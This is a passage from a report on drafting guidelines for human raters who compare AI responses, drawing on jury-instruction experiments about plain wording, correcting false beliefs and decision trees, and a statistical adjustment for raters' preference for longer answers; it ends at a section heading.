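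Severance and Loftus tried to fix both problems. They rewrote Washington's pattern instructions on intent, reasonable doubt, earlier convictions and jurors' general duties, and revised their drafts until two legal experts were satisfied. They showed 216 students the staged burglary trial from their earlier experiment. A third heard no instructions, a third the pattern instructions, and a third the new version.

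They and Greene then compared the pattern and revised instructions on 306 people who had served as jurors or were waiting at a Seattle courthouse to be assigned to a trial. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both experiments.

| Group and test | No instructions | Pattern | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all comprehension items | 29.3 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Students, all application items | 44 | 39 | 32 |
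| Jurors, all comprehension items | – | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Jurors, intent | – | 36.6 | 35.1 |
| Jurors, earlier convictions | – | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Jurors, reasonable doubt | – | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| Jurors, general duties | – | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Among students, the revised version reduced comprehension errors by about one question in 30 compared with the pattern version, which was not statistically significant. It improved application more, and that improvement was significant. This is the opposite of Elwork and colleagues' result, and it is more useful to a developer because raters have to apply their guideline.

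The advantage nearly disappeared among the jurors. The new wording reduced their errors by less than half a question in 30, and it made a significant difference only on the limiting instruction about earlier convictions. The pattern version allowed jurors to use a conviction to judge the defendant's testimony "and for no other purpose". The revised version said in a separate sentence that they could not use it to decide whether the defendant was guilty. The new wording also helped jurors apply the law on this topic to new stories, but it made no significant difference on the other two topics with stories.

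Jurors who deliberated seemed to benefit more. Their comprehension errors fell from 25.4% to 20.8%, just short of statistical significance. Severance and colleagues credit the combination of clear language and discussion. But only the jurors who deliberated got a written copy of the instructions, so they may have done better because they could read the text.

#### Wording or new information?

The revised instructions also contained information that the originals lacked. In the earlier experiment, 29% of students doubted that anyone could prove a mental state such as intent, so the researchers added a sentence saying that this can be proved. That sentence rules out one of the wrong options in their multiple-choice test. The new text on reasonable doubt also stated that the defendant need not prove "his or her innocence or any fact", which more or less reveals the answer to the story about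 the hot-wired car.

Some or all of the students' improvement may have come from the added sentences, which gave them information the original had left out. Adding missing information is good drafting, but these experiments can't separate its effect from the effect of shorter sentences and more common words.

Another experiment suggests that simpler language alone has limits. About ten judges had told Severance and colleagues informally that the revisions didn't go far enough, so the researchers wrote a "supersimplified" version. Students who heard it understood no more than students who heard the pattern instructions, though they applied the reasonable-doubt instruction better.

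The researchers also sent versions of the instructions to judges across the country, and 110 completed the questionnaire. On a scale from −2 to +2, the judges rated the legal adequacy of the intent instruction at 0.77 in the revised version, 0.48 in the pattern version and −0.28 in the supersimplified one. They may have rated the supersimplified version lowest because it described intent as a "deliberate purpose", and the word "deliberate" does not appear in the other two. Simplifying a rule can change its meaning, and it may take an expert to notice the change.

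#### Did verdicts change?

The evidence on verdicts is thin. Among students who deliberated, 14 of 36 voted guilty with no instructions, 6 of 36 with the pattern instructions, and 1 of 36 with the revised instructions. Severance and Loftus report that instructions had a significant effect on verdicts. But the students deliberated in juries of six, and all six guilty votes in the pattern group came from a single jury.

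Wording had no significant effect on verdicts across all 306 jurors. In one subgroup, serving jurors who deliberated, 22% voted guilty with the pattern version and 8% with the revised one. Severance and colleagues mark this difference as significant, but it amounts to about eight people against three, again in juries of six.

### Randall's Massachusetts studies

More recent experiments come from Massachusetts, where the bar association wanted evidence before it asked judges to accept new instructions. *Tackling Legalese* found that people had more trouble understanding instructions that contained passive verbs and presupposed information (facts that a sentence takes for granted). *Improving Jury Instructions* (Randall, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a first comparison of the current instructions with plain-English versions. In it, 58 students listened to six instructions and answered true/false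 questions. Students got 77% right after hearing the current versions and 84% after hearing the plain-English ones.

Two larger experiments also varied whether people had the text in front of them while they listened. The first involved 214 students, and the second involved 389 Massachusetts residents recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The percentages are the share of answers that were correct.

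| Group | Current, listening | Plain, listening | Current, reading and listening | Plain, reading and listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 83% | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Online workers | 67% | 79% | 80% | 85% |

The students improved by only three percentage points, whether or not they were reading. The improvement across both conditions was barely significant (p = 0.049) and came from just two of the six instructions. Randall argues that the students had little room to improve because they already understood most of the original text. The online workers, who had a wider range of education, started lower and gained more. Their comprehension of all six instructions rose significantly.

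Online workers are also more like AI raters, at least on crowdsourced projects. But raters read their guidelines, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. There the workers gained five points, not twelve, and the gain was not significant by the usual standard. Giving the workers the old text to read helped as much as rewriting it for people who could only listen. Raters already have the text in front of them, so a developer who expects a twelve-point improvement from plain English will probably be disappointed.

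A five-point gain on a true/false test may mean more than it seems to, because guessing alone scores 50%. If workers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 60% of the answers with the old text and 70% with the new one. But Randall had no group without instructions, so we can't tell how many of those answers the workers knew before reading them.

It is also unclear which changes helped. Randall found that comprehension of the six current instructions fell as the share of passive verbs and legal terms rose, with a correlation of −0.7. With only six instructions, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. The two hardest instructions may also deal with harder ideas. One of them explains the standard of proof in civil cases, which would confuse many people however it was worded.

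The plain version of that instruction changed many things at once. It has no passive verbs (the original had eleven) and half as many negatives. It explains "a preponderance of the evidence" immediately, whereas the original used the phrase three times before defining it. It also includes the rule for when the evidence is equally strong on both sides (decide for the defendant), which the original left jurors to work out. As in the Washington experiments, the plain wording came with extra information.

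A newer study, *Reading or Listening Between the Lines* (Grixoni and Demir, 2025), found weaker effects of reading. It divided 60 students into five groups that differed in how they received plain-language instructions from Utah and whether they could keep the text. The results didn't fully support the prediction that people with both spoken and written instructions would do better. With about a dozen students in each group, though, the study could easily have missed an improvement as large as Randall's. The students also explained their choices, and some correct answers rested on a misunderstanding of the instruction.

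### Hard words or hard ideas?

Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises the most serious challenge to plain-English rewriting, an article by Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017). They wanted to know which kind of simplification matters. Most experiments can't show this, because one rewrite may shorten a text, simplify its language and remove a difficult idea all at once.

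So they compared instructions across published studies. They collected 121 instructions from 75 studies, in which 12,184 mock jurors had given verdicts. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were university students, and 98 of the instructions came from criminal cases. The researchers coded each instruction on five features:

- how complex its language was
- how complex its legal concepts were
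- how much information it contained
- how much of the text was supplementary material around the key principles
- whether people heard it or could read it

Baguley and colleagues also coded which verdict the instructions' content mainly pointed towards. For example, an instruction on what the prosecution must show to prove murder would point towards conviction, while one on the insanity defence would point towards acquittal. They reasoned that if jurors apply an instruction, their verdicts should lean in the same direction as its content.

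| Feature | Did verdicts follow the content more closely? |
|---|---|
| Simpler concepts | Yes |
| Less supplementary material | Yes |
| Simpler language | No |
| Less information overall | No |
| Written format | No |

They concluded that complex legal concepts, rather than complex language, are the main cause of jurors' difficulties. This would explain why plain-English rewrites produce such modest gains. It also gives some support to decision aids, such as a list of questions in order, because these cut away material around the key principles. (The researchers had to leave flow charts out of their analysis because they couldn't code them.)

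Unexpectedly, shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, whichever verdict the content favoured. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors with less to consider may feel less doubt. A developer who shortens a guideline might check whether raters then judge responses more harshly, although nobody knows whether this effect exists outside mock trials.

#### Why the comparison cannot settle the cause

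Baguley and colleagues call their results "strong evidence", but a comparison between studies can't support that claim, because the studies differed in their crimes, evidence and participants as well as their instructions. If the plainest instructions happened to come from studies with overwhelming evidence of guilt, nearly everyone would convict whichever verdict the instructions favoured, and plain language would appear to have no effect. The positive findings have the same problem. Researchers who wrote about simple concepts may also have used simple cases, in which jurors would have reached the expected verdict anyway.

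Verdicts are also an indirect measure of understanding, since a juror can understand the insanity defence and still convict because the defendant was sane. Difficult concepts probably tend to appear in difficult sentences, too. To separate the effects of concept and wording statistically, researchers need plenty of examples of hard ideas in easy language and easy ideas in hard language, and published studies may contain few of either.

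The experiments don't have these problems, and their results favor plain English. Randall's online workers answered questions about the same six instructions, and the groups who got plain versions did better. According to The Jury Expert, Charrow and Charrow found that complex language hurt comprehension more than complex law did. But the successful rewrites also supplied missing information, so they don't prove that language was the problem either.

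Plain wording probably helps a little, and helps most when people can't read the text or have less education. Baguley and colleagues' conclusion also fits the Arizona recordings, where most errors came from gaps and from how separate rules fitted together. Someone with a day to work on a guideline should probably spend an hour on the sentences and the rest on decisions the text leaves open.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving each group of people one of four versions of the same instruction: the original, one with simpler sentences, one with the missing information added, and one with both changes. Everyone would judge the same case, so differences between the groups could only come from the text or from chance.

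### Has anyone tested wording on raters?

The labelling experiments described so far didn't isolate the effect of wording either. Röttger and colleagues compared a detailed guideline with a short definition, and Pradhan and colleagues added rulings on ambiguous cases. A study by He and colleagues did rewrite individual rules, but it also changed what some of them required, and its readers were AI models. None of these experiments used preference raters. The case for plain wording in rater guidelines therefore rests mostly on studies of people listening to legal instructions.

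Some of the advice probably still applies to rating guidelines. Raters may not be native speakers of the guideline's language, they often work quickly, and a clear sentence takes no more work than an unclear one. The risk is that the drafter changes the rule while rewording it.

### The invented rule, line by line

The invented rule is only 15 words long and has no passive verbs, but it has several of the other problems. "Provided that" is lawyers' English for "if". "Not materially less" makes the reader combine a negative with a comparison. The rule also leaves out what to compare the response's safety with and what to do when the condition fails. The table shows each repair separately.

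| Repair | New wording | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "provided that" and "not" | "unless it is materially less safe or accurate" | None |
| Finish the comparison | "less safe or less accurate than the other response" | None intended, but raters can no longer compare the response with an ideal answer |
| Say what to do when the exception applies | "choose the other response" | The original only implied this |
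| Replace "materially less safe" | "clearly more likely to get someone hurt" | Probably narrower, since some raters won't count fraud or loss of privacy as getting hurt |
| Replace "materially less accurate" | "makes a mistake that the other response does not make, and the mistake could change what the user does" | Narrower, since a wrong date in a history answer may no longer count |
| Rule out trade-offs | "however helpful the first one is" | None for the drafter, but it contradicts Ana's reading |
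| Cover pairs in which both responses have a problem | "mark the pair for review" | A new policy |

Only the first two repairs are purely a matter of wording. "Materially" is hard to replace. "Much less accurate" would be plain English, but one fatal dose doesn't make a long answer much less accurate overall. "Seriously" might set the bar too high. The wording in the table uses the user's next action as the test. That suits medical questions but may be wrong for a student's essay. Someone with authority over the policy has to approve that choice, as the legal experts had to approve Severance and Loftus's drafts.

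Put together, the repairs give this version:

> Choose the more helpful response, unless one of these is true:
>
> 1. It is clearly more likely than the other response to get someone hurt.
> 2. It makes a mistake that the other response does not make, and the mistake could change what the user does.
>
> If either is true, choose the other response, however helpful the first one is. If the other response also has one of these problems, mark the pair for review.

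The rewritten rule is nearly five times as long as the original, mostly because it answers questions that the original left to the rater. It should help Dan, because a wrong dose could change what the user does even if the question was mostly about side effects. It should also help Ana. It doesn't help Eva, who already understood the rule.

It also doesn't resolve the painkiller pair, where one response adds that doctors sometimes prescribe more than the limit on the packet. Two careful raters could still disagree about whether that response is "clearly more likely" to get someone hurt. Different wording won't settle this, so the developer needs to decide how the pair should be rated and attach the decision as an example.

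The order of the sentences is debatable. Tiersma advises drafters to put the general rule before its exceptions, as this version does, but also to put the most important things first. A developer may think safety matters more than helpfulness, which is why the version proposed earlier for a trial began with safety and accuracy. Either order could work, and the only way to choose is to try both on raters.

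A trial could also separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of added information, which the jury experiments did not do. One group of raters would get the original rule, a second would get a version with only the first two repairs ("Choose the more helpful response unless it is materially less safe or less accurate than the other response"), and a third would get the full version. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of clearer wording, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the extra rulings.

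The effect of wording alone may be small, so the trial would have to be large. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 80% to 85% correct, the size of the gain among Randall's readers, would take about 900 raters per group if each judges one critical pair. If each judges ten, it would take roughly 250 to 500, depending on how similar each rater's answers are to one another. The three versions also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a wrong date in a history answer might be a material error under the original rule but irrelevant under the full version. The trial should therefore use only critical pairs on which all three versions require the same choice.

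## Correcting prior beliefs and saying what does not count

People can misapply even a clearly worded rule if they already have a wrong idea of what it covers. In 1991 the psychologist Vicki Smith asked people to list the features of a robbery. According to Gordon's *Through the Eyes of Jurors*, 75% wrote that the robber takes something of value, 73% that the robber is armed, and 31% that the crime happens in a home. Under the law, a robber takes property from a person by force or the threat of force. The property can be worthless, the robber can be unarmed, and the robbery can happen anywhere.

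People also use these ideas differently from how the law uses a definition. Smith (1993), in *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, explains that a legal definition is a set of conditions, and a juror should convict only if the prosecution has proved all the necessary ones. But people in the 1991 study seemed to compare each story with a typical example of the crime. They convicted more often when the story resembled that example, even though every story met the legal definition. Hearing the judge's definition first made no difference to their verdicts.

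Raters may likewise have a picture of an inaccurate answer, perhaps one that rambles or contradicts itself. A lively, well-organised answer with one wrong dose doesn't fit that picture. Plain wording doesn't necessarily help because, as Smith wrote in a line that Gordon quotes, "colloquial terms carry colloquial baggage". If the drafter replaces "materially less accurate" with "makes a mistake", raters will still bring their own idea of what a mistake looks like.

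### Four experiments on burglary and kidnapping

In a 1993 paper, Smith tested several ways to stop people from relying on such ideas. In the first experiment, 85 psychology students listened to recorded instructions and gave verdicts on twelve short stories. Six were burglaries, meaning that someone knowingly entered a building without authority, intending to commit a felony inside. Four of these were typical, such as one where a man picks the lock of a house while the owners are on holiday and takes their stereo and jewellery. The other two were unusual. In one, a sacked deliveryman climbs into his old employer's warehouse and starts a fire, which burns out without damaging anything.

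Students who heard only general instructions convicted in 99% of the typical burglaries and 22% of the unusual ones. Students who also heard the legal definition convicted in 100% and 39%, but the rise from 22% to 39% was not statistically significant. The students probably understood the facts, because when Smith asked other students whether each of the three conditions was met, they found all three satisfied in 88% of the unusual burglaries.

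Smith also tried leaving out the word "burglary", hoping that students would then rely only on the definition. They convicted more often in the unusual cases, but they had come up with their own names for the crime. Nearly half called it "breaking and entering", which fits the warehouse story, and they judged 82% of the unusual burglaries correctly, compared with 60% for students who chose other names. In a second experiment, on kidnapping, more than 90% of the students worked out the right name, and leaving it out had no significant effect.

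In the third experiment, some students heard an explicit warning not to rely on their own notion of kidnapping. The warning included the sentence "You must disregard how typical or atypical the facts sound," but it didn't help either.

For the fourth experiment, Smith corrected, one by one, the false beliefs about kidnapping that people had listed most often. Smith's instruction explained that many people think kidnapping requires a ransom demand, but it doesn't. It added that the victim doesn't have to be a child, that kidnapping a child doesn't have to involve a custody battle, and that the kidnapper doesn't have to take the victim anywhere. The legal definition came after these corrections.

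The table gives conviction rates for the unusual crimes, where the correct rate was 100%.

| What Smith added or changed | General instructions only | With the legal definition | With the definition and the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out the name (burglary) | 22% | 39% | 65–69% |
| Left out the name (kidnapping) | 60% | 73% | 65–78% |
| Told students to disregard their own ideas | 55% | 60% | 65% |
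| Corrected each false belief | 57% | 69% | 90% |

Some stories described events that resembled kidnapping but weren't, such as a divorced father picking up his daughter from school on the wrong weekend. Students convicted in 39% of these stories with general instructions, 17% with the definition, and 16% with the definition and the corrections. So the corrections did not simply make students more willing to convict, and the definition alone helped them rule out lookalikes. Smith suggests that this is the easier task because a reader has to notice only one missing condition.

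The 90% is a bit less impressive because the corrections came close to giving students the answer. In one of the two unusual kidnappings, drug dealers catch an investigator in their hideout and lock him in. He is an adult, nobody demands a ransom, and the dealers don't take him anywhere. The corrections covered all three points. They would probably help much less with a false belief that the drafter hadn't thought of. Every correction also made the crime broader than students had assumed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people accept a correction that makes a category narrower.

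Smith mentions other limits. The stories were short and their facts were clear, unlike the evidence in most trials. The students also heard the instructions before they read the stories, whereas jurors get most of theirs after the evidence, when they may already favour a verdict. Raters read the guideline first, so the order in the experiment is closer to their work.

### When people understand a correction but don't believe it

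According to Gordon, English and Sales (1997) objected that people in Smith's 1991 study may have relied on their own ideas only because the standard pattern instructions it used were too hard to understand. Smith acknowledges that plain English may have contributed to the success of the corrections in 1993. But the warning to disregard one's own ideas failed even though it was also in plain English.

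Corrections have also worked on a harder subject, death penalty law. In *Improving Comprehension of Capital Sentencing Instructions*, Otto, Applegate and Davis (2007) randomly assigned people to hear either Florida's pattern instructions or the same instructions with added statements that named and refuted common misconceptions. The second group understood the law better. The test measured comprehension, though, so it can't show whether the corrections would change a defendant's sentence.

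An unpublished experiment by Diamond and Casper suggests that jurors may understand an instruction and still not believe it. As Gordon describes it, some jurors heard that a murderer who escaped the death penalty would serve life without parole, while others heard that the prison term was unspecified. The researchers expected fewer death sentences in the first group, but the rates were almost identical. Jurors apparently didn't believe the instruction because they thought prisoners with such sentences got out eventually.

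A rater can have the same kind of doubt. Suppose the guideline says that length doesn't matter, but raters suspect that the developer's checks favour long answers. Restating the guideline more clearly won't convince them. The developer has to make sure the checks follow the guideline, and could then show raters a few short answers that won.

Even people who accept a correction may keep part of the old belief. Gordon describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After the researchers explained that they had chosen the scores in advance, people with high scores still believed they had done well. In another experiment, people read case histories that linked firefighters' success to their taste for risk. They still believed in the link after learning that the histories were fictitious, especially if they had come up with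 an explanation for it.

That last result is slightly awkward for a developer who asks raters to explain their choices, because a rater who writes a good argument for a wrong choice might become more attached to that choice. Finding out what raters think seems worth this small risk, but the risk is a reason to send corrections soon after the pilot.

### Contrast

Contrasting a rule with a familiar one may help people who would otherwise confuse the two. In Arizona civil trials, a plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more probably true than not. Some jurors instead applied the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", which the written instructions did not include. Diamond and colleagues counted 175 comments about the standard or burden of proof, and 19% of them were wrong. Typically, the error came from a single juror who used the criminal standard.

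In 15 trials, a lawyer's closing argument explained the civil standard by contrasting it with another, nearly always the criminal standard. Jurors made errors about the civil standard in two of these trials (13%). In another 19 trials, the lawyers discussed the standard without a contrast, and jurors made errors in eight (42%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight. The lawyers also chose whether to draw the contrast, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

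Diamond and colleagues still favour contrast, partly because it helps students in other subjects, and some courts include it in their instructions. It adds one sentence to a guideline. Many raters have worked on other projects, where they may have been asked to pick the better answer overall. For them, the guideline could say, "This project does not ask you to weigh accuracy against helpfulness, although others may." This is meant for raters like Ana, who treats accuracy as one quality among several.

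### Examples and stories

Gordon recommends worked examples because beginners have little relevant knowledge to connect a new rule to. Connecticut's instruction on circumstantial evidence asks jurors to imagine going to bed when there is no snow on the ground and waking up to find snow with footprints across it. They didn't see the snow fall or anyone walk by, but they can conclude that both happened. A federal instruction defines circumstantial evidence as "proof of one or more facts from which you could find another fact". Gordon seems right to expect the snow example to help jurors more.

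There is some experimental evidence for stories. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested short stories that AI models wrote to illustrate legal doctrines. In randomised trials on ten doctrines, some people with no legal training read only a definition from Wikipedia, and others read the definition and a story. Among non-native speakers of English, the stories improved comprehension, and those who read them remembered more in a follow-up test. Stories helped both native and non-native speakers relate the doctrines to their own lives.

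It isn't clear that the storytelling caused the improvement. In a sample of 20 doctrines, the definitions averaged about 150 words and GPT-4's stories about 320, so people given both had roughly three times as much text to learn from. The stories were also much easier to read, at about an eighth-grade level by a standard formula, compared with US college level for the definitions. An AI model wrote the test questions from the definition and the story together, which may have favoured people who had read the story. A plain explanation of the same length might have worked just as well. Still, the result is useful to drafters deciding whether examples are worth the space, because many raters work in a second language.

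Examples can also mislead raters. Parmar and colleagues found in 2023 that the examples in labelling instructions shape the data workers produce. If every example in a preference guideline shows a short, correct answer beating a long, wrong one, raters could reasonably conclude that they should prefer short answers.

A drafter can reduce this risk by choosing examples in which the irrelevant feature appears sometimes in the better answer and sometimes in the worse one. Suppose one answer to a medical question contains either a wrong dose or a wrong publication year for a book it mentions in passing.

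| Longer response | Shorter response | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful, but with a wrong dose | Less helpful, no errors | Shorter |
| Less helpful, no errors | More helpful, but with a wrong dose | Longer |
| More helpful, but with a wrong year | Less helpful, no errors | Longer |
| Less helpful, no errors | More helpful, but with a wrong year | Shorter |

A rater who always picks the longer answer gets two of these four choices right, as does a rater who always picks the answer without errors. Only the importance of the error explains all four. Smith's results also suggest using wrong answers that look good, because raters need less help to spot errors in sloppy answers.

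### Why leaving a topic out fails

More than half of the Arizona jurors' comprehension errors were omission errors, and courts had left some of the missing topics out of the instructions on purpose. Diamond and colleagues attribute these deliberate omissions to the fear that mentioning a subject such as insurance would make jurors think about it. Utah's drafting guidelines tell courts not to instruct jurors about things they don't need to know.

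This policy makes sense for topics that jurors wouldn't otherwise think of, but jurors already know that drivers have insurance and that lawyers charge fees. In 31 of the 50 Arizona cases, jurors discussed insurance while showing no sign that they knew it was irrelevant. One juror reasoned that the money wouldn't come out of the defendant's pocket, because otherwise there would have been no trial. Jurors in another case wondered whether the plaintiff was young enough to be on his parents' policy.

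Some jurors guessed that an insurer had already paid the plaintiff, so they wanted to award less. Others guessed that the plaintiff would have to pay a lawyer, so they wanted to award more. At least three juries adjusted their awards for something that was not on the judge's list of damages. Jurors or judges corrected only 38% of the errors about insurance and similar sources of payment.

Juries sent judges 52 questions during deliberations, and 17 were about insurance, lawyers' fees or other costs. Judges answered 15 of those 17 by telling the jury not to consider the matter. They could have told every jury this in the instructions at the start.

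Diamond and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Name the factor and say that it doesn't count.
- Say that the list of damages is complete, so jurors should not add anything to it. This would also cover less common topics, such as taxes.
- Give a reason. For insurance, the judge could explain that jurors have no way of finding out who is insured or for how much.

Arizona and several other states have since adopted an instruction that tells jurors insurance is irrelevant but gives no real explanation. Diamond and colleagues think that jurors who accept a reason will be more willing and better able to put a subject aside, and they call for research to test this. They are less hopeful about lawyers' fees. Many jurors think that full compensation should cover the cost of suing, and it's not obvious that they are wrong.

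A pilot with raters can show which topics the guidelines need to address. If several raters explain a choice by saying that the answer was longer or friendlier, leaving that topic out hasn't stopped them from considering it. The guidelines shouldn't mention topics that no rater brings up, such as the font.

The developer has to be careful with the second remedy. The invented rule gives two reasons to reject the more helpful response, safety and accuracy, and the drafter can safely call that list complete. But nobody could list everything that makes an answer helpful. If the guidelines called such a list complete, raters would have to ignore any good quality the drafter forgot.

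### The limits of deliberate ignoring

Getting people to ignore something is harder than telling them a fact. Smith cites two experiments from the 1970s in which mock jurors did not, or could not, disregard evidence when the judge told them to. Similarly, a 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence tended to keep influencing verdicts after the judge told jurors to ignore it, although jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling.

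Some of this may be unwillingness. A juror who hears that the defendant confessed, and then hears that the confession doesn't count, may want to convict a guilty person regardless. But Diamond and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that highly motivated people can fail to suppress a thought, and that influences they don't notice can affect their judgments. They don't expect a good explanation to solve this problem for evidence that seems central to the case, such as a witness's criminal record. (The Washington limiting instruction on earlier convictions did reduce application errors, so such instructions aren't always useless.)

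A reason for disregarding something probably works better if it gives people grounds to doubt it. Jurors who are told that a recording is too unclear to rely on have a reason to doubt what they heard, but jurors who are told that the police had no warrant do not, because an illegal recording can still be accurate. Similarly, telling raters that "the company doesn't want you to consider length" is unlikely to persuade those who think that long answers are better. Telling them that "a longer answer often repeats itself" at least gives them something to check.

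Raters who are supposed to ignore length have a difficulty that jurors don't, because the longer answer is still on the screen, while a juror can forget a remark from the second day of a trial.

### Length, tone, formatting and agreement

Raters may reward an answer for its length, confident tone, formatting or agreement with the user, even if the guideline never mentions these qualities. In the study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements between raters to length, level of detail and format. If all raters preferred long answers, that preference would cause no disagreement, but the reward model would still learn it.

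Whether preferring longer answers is a mistake depends on what the developer asked for. Under the marks proposed earlier, "more helpful" was the rater's own preference, so a rater who likes detailed answers is doing the job correctly. The developer can't call that preference a bias just because it dislikes the result. But a rater who assumes a longer answer is more thorough without reading closely is making a mistake, because the extra length may add nothing. The developer can correct that assumption without trying to change the rater's taste.

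"Ignore length" would be a poor instruction even if raters could follow it, because length matters when the user asked for two sentences or when repetition buries the useful part of an answer. Smith's corrections suggest a better approach, which is to name the assumption and say what is wrong with it.

| Feature | What a rater may assume | Correction | When the feature does count |
|---|---|---|---|
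| Length | A longer answer is more thorough | Extra words may add nothing | The user asked for a certain length, or padding hides the answer |
| Confident tone | The writer who sounds sure knows more | A confident answer can be wrong and a cautious one right | The caution is so heavy that the user gets no answer |
| Formatting | Headings and bullet points show careful work | They can decorate a weak answer | They make steps or comparisons easier to follow |
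| Agreement | A helpful answer takes the user's side | An answer that corrects the user can help more | The user is right |

The evidence for this approach comes from students who judged crime stories and from a comprehension test on death penalty law, so the developer should test it on its own raters first. It could randomly assign the raters to a guideline that doesn't mention length, one that says "ignore length", or one that contains the correction.

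The test would need two kinds of pairs. In the first, both responses give the same information, but one has 100 words of padding. In the second, one response is longer because it includes something the user needs. A successful correction should make raters choose the padded response less often without making them choose the fuller one less often. If they start to pick the shorter response in both kinds, they have merely learned from the line to dislike length. Smith used stories like the one about the divorced father for a similar check.

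### Correcting the data afterwards

The developer can also leave the guideline alone and adjust for length statistically. It adds a term to the formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + β(L(A) − L(B)))

Here q is the quality of a response apart from its length, L is its length in hundreds of words, and β (beta) is the advantage from each extra hundred words. The developer estimates β and q together, then trains the AI on q alone. In 2024 the Arena website began offering a similar adjustment for length and formatting in its rankings of AI models.

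Suppose response A has 100 words, response B has 300, and 60% of raters choose B. Without an adjustment, B leads by 0.41. If β is 0.3, B's extra 200 words account for a lead of 0.6. Subtracting that puts A ahead by 0.19, so about 55% of raters would choose A if the two responses were equally long.

It is hard to know what β measures, because longer answers often contain more useful information and the estimate of β may partly reflect that. In the example, perhaps only 0.1 of the 0.3 comes from a preference for length itself, and the other 0.2 comes from useful detail. The correct adjustment is then 0.2 in total, and B still leads by 0.21. So the AI learns to imitate a different answer depending on which of two plausible values of β is used.

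The padded pairs can help, because only the number of words differs. If β is 0.1, about 52.5% of raters will choose the response with 100 words of padding. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 3,100 independent judgments, and more if each rater judges several pairs. Even then, padding may affect choices differently in a medical answer than in a story.

Each method has problems the other avoids. An adjustment doesn't depend on raters' ability to ignore something, and the developer can apply it to data it has already collected. But it works only for features a computer can measure. Counting words or bullet points is easy, but judging whether a tone is too confident, or whether an answer agrees with the user for a bad reason, is much harder. An adjustment also can't make up for checks that raters didn't do. If they choose the longer answer to a medical question without checking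 the dose, subtracting the effect of length won't show which dose was right.

It therefore seems sensible to correct raters' assumptions first and then adjust for any remaining effect of length. The developer should re-estimate β whenever it changes the guideline, because an adjustment based on raters' habits under the old guideline could overcorrect.

### Lines for the invented rule

The rewritten rule told raters to choose the more helpful response unless it was clearly more likely to get someone hurt or made a mistake that could change what the user does. These lines could follow it:

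> These are the only two reasons to reject the more helpful response. You may have to weigh accuracy against helpfulness on other projects, but not on this one. A well-written, confident answer can contain a dangerous mistake, even though many people expect wrong answers to look careless, so the facts in both answers need checking. Extra words, headings and bullet points help only if they give the user something useful or make the answer easier to follow, though many people assume that a longer answer is more helpful. The AI learns from your choices, so if people choose answers because they are long, it learns to add words. A helpful answer can disagree with the user, and it should say so if the user is wrong about something important.

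The last paragraph gives a reason, which might matter to Eva, who understood the original rule but thought it was silly. The sentence about disagreeing with the user is new policy, so someone with authority over policy has to approve it.

The additions total more than 100 words, and most raters probably won't need all of them. Extra material may also make the main rule harder to apply, as Baguley and colleagues' comparison suggested. The drafter should therefore start by correcting the false beliefs that are most common in the pilot, and drop any line that makes no difference on the test pairs.

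## Breaking the decision into steps

A guideline can have clear sentences and still not tell raters what to check first or when to stop. Ana gets these steps wrong when she weighs accuracy against helpfulness. Some courts try to prevent similar errors by giving jurors a list of questions to answer in a fixed order.

### How courts turn law into questions

Lawyers have several names for these lists, including decision tree, flow chart, "route to verdict" (in England) and "question trail" (in Australia and New Zealand). Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. *Tempest in a Teapot* (Comiskey, 2016) describes a list for first-degree murder from a leading Canadian manual. Suppose a man punches a stranger outside a bar, and the stranger falls, hits his head and dies.

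1. Did the defendant cause the victim's death? Yes. (If not, he is not guilty.)
2. Did he cause it unlawfully? Yes, because the punch was an assault.
3. Did he have the state of mind required for murder? No, if the jurors think he only wanted to knock the man down. They stop here and find him guilty of manslaughter.
4. Was the murder planned and deliberate? The jurors never reach this question. If they had, "yes" would have meant first-degree murder and "no" second-degree murder.

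The third question is only a reminder, because the tree doesn't explain what state of mind murder requires. New Zealand judges go further and write the facts of the case into the questions. Courts of New Zealand's *Assault with a weapon (Section 202C(1)(a) Crimes Act 1961)* uses the example of a Mr Smith, who allegedly hit a woman with a beer glass. Jurors first decide whether they are sure he struck her intentionally, then whether the glass was in his hand, and then whether he intentionally used it as a weapon. A juror who thinks Mr Smith may have forgotten he was holding the glass can answer no to the question about the weapon without knowing how the statute defines the offence. Researchers call such questions "fact-based", and one of the researchers explains in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that the aim was to "take the law out of the jury's decision-making".

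The drafters also put reminders and definitions where jurors need them. According to Courts of New Zealand's *A guide to the question trails*, every question begins "Are you sure that", which reminds jurors of the standard of proof. The trail in Courts of New Zealand's *Burglary (Section 231 Crimes Act 1961)* defines "entered" directly below the question that uses the word. Judges can drop a question only if someone has expressly conceded the point.

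Jurors who follow a trail report only their verdict. Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverging Decisions* that some American civil courts ask jurors for more than a verdict. Rater projects could copy any of these arrangements.

| Device | What the jury reports | Who works out the result | Equivalent for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question trail | The verdict | The jury | Raters follow a list and submit one choice |
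| General verdict with written questions | The verdict and the answers | The jury | Raters submit their answers and a choice |
| Special verdict | The answers | The judge | Raters submit their answers, and software picks the response |

### Do the lists help jurors?

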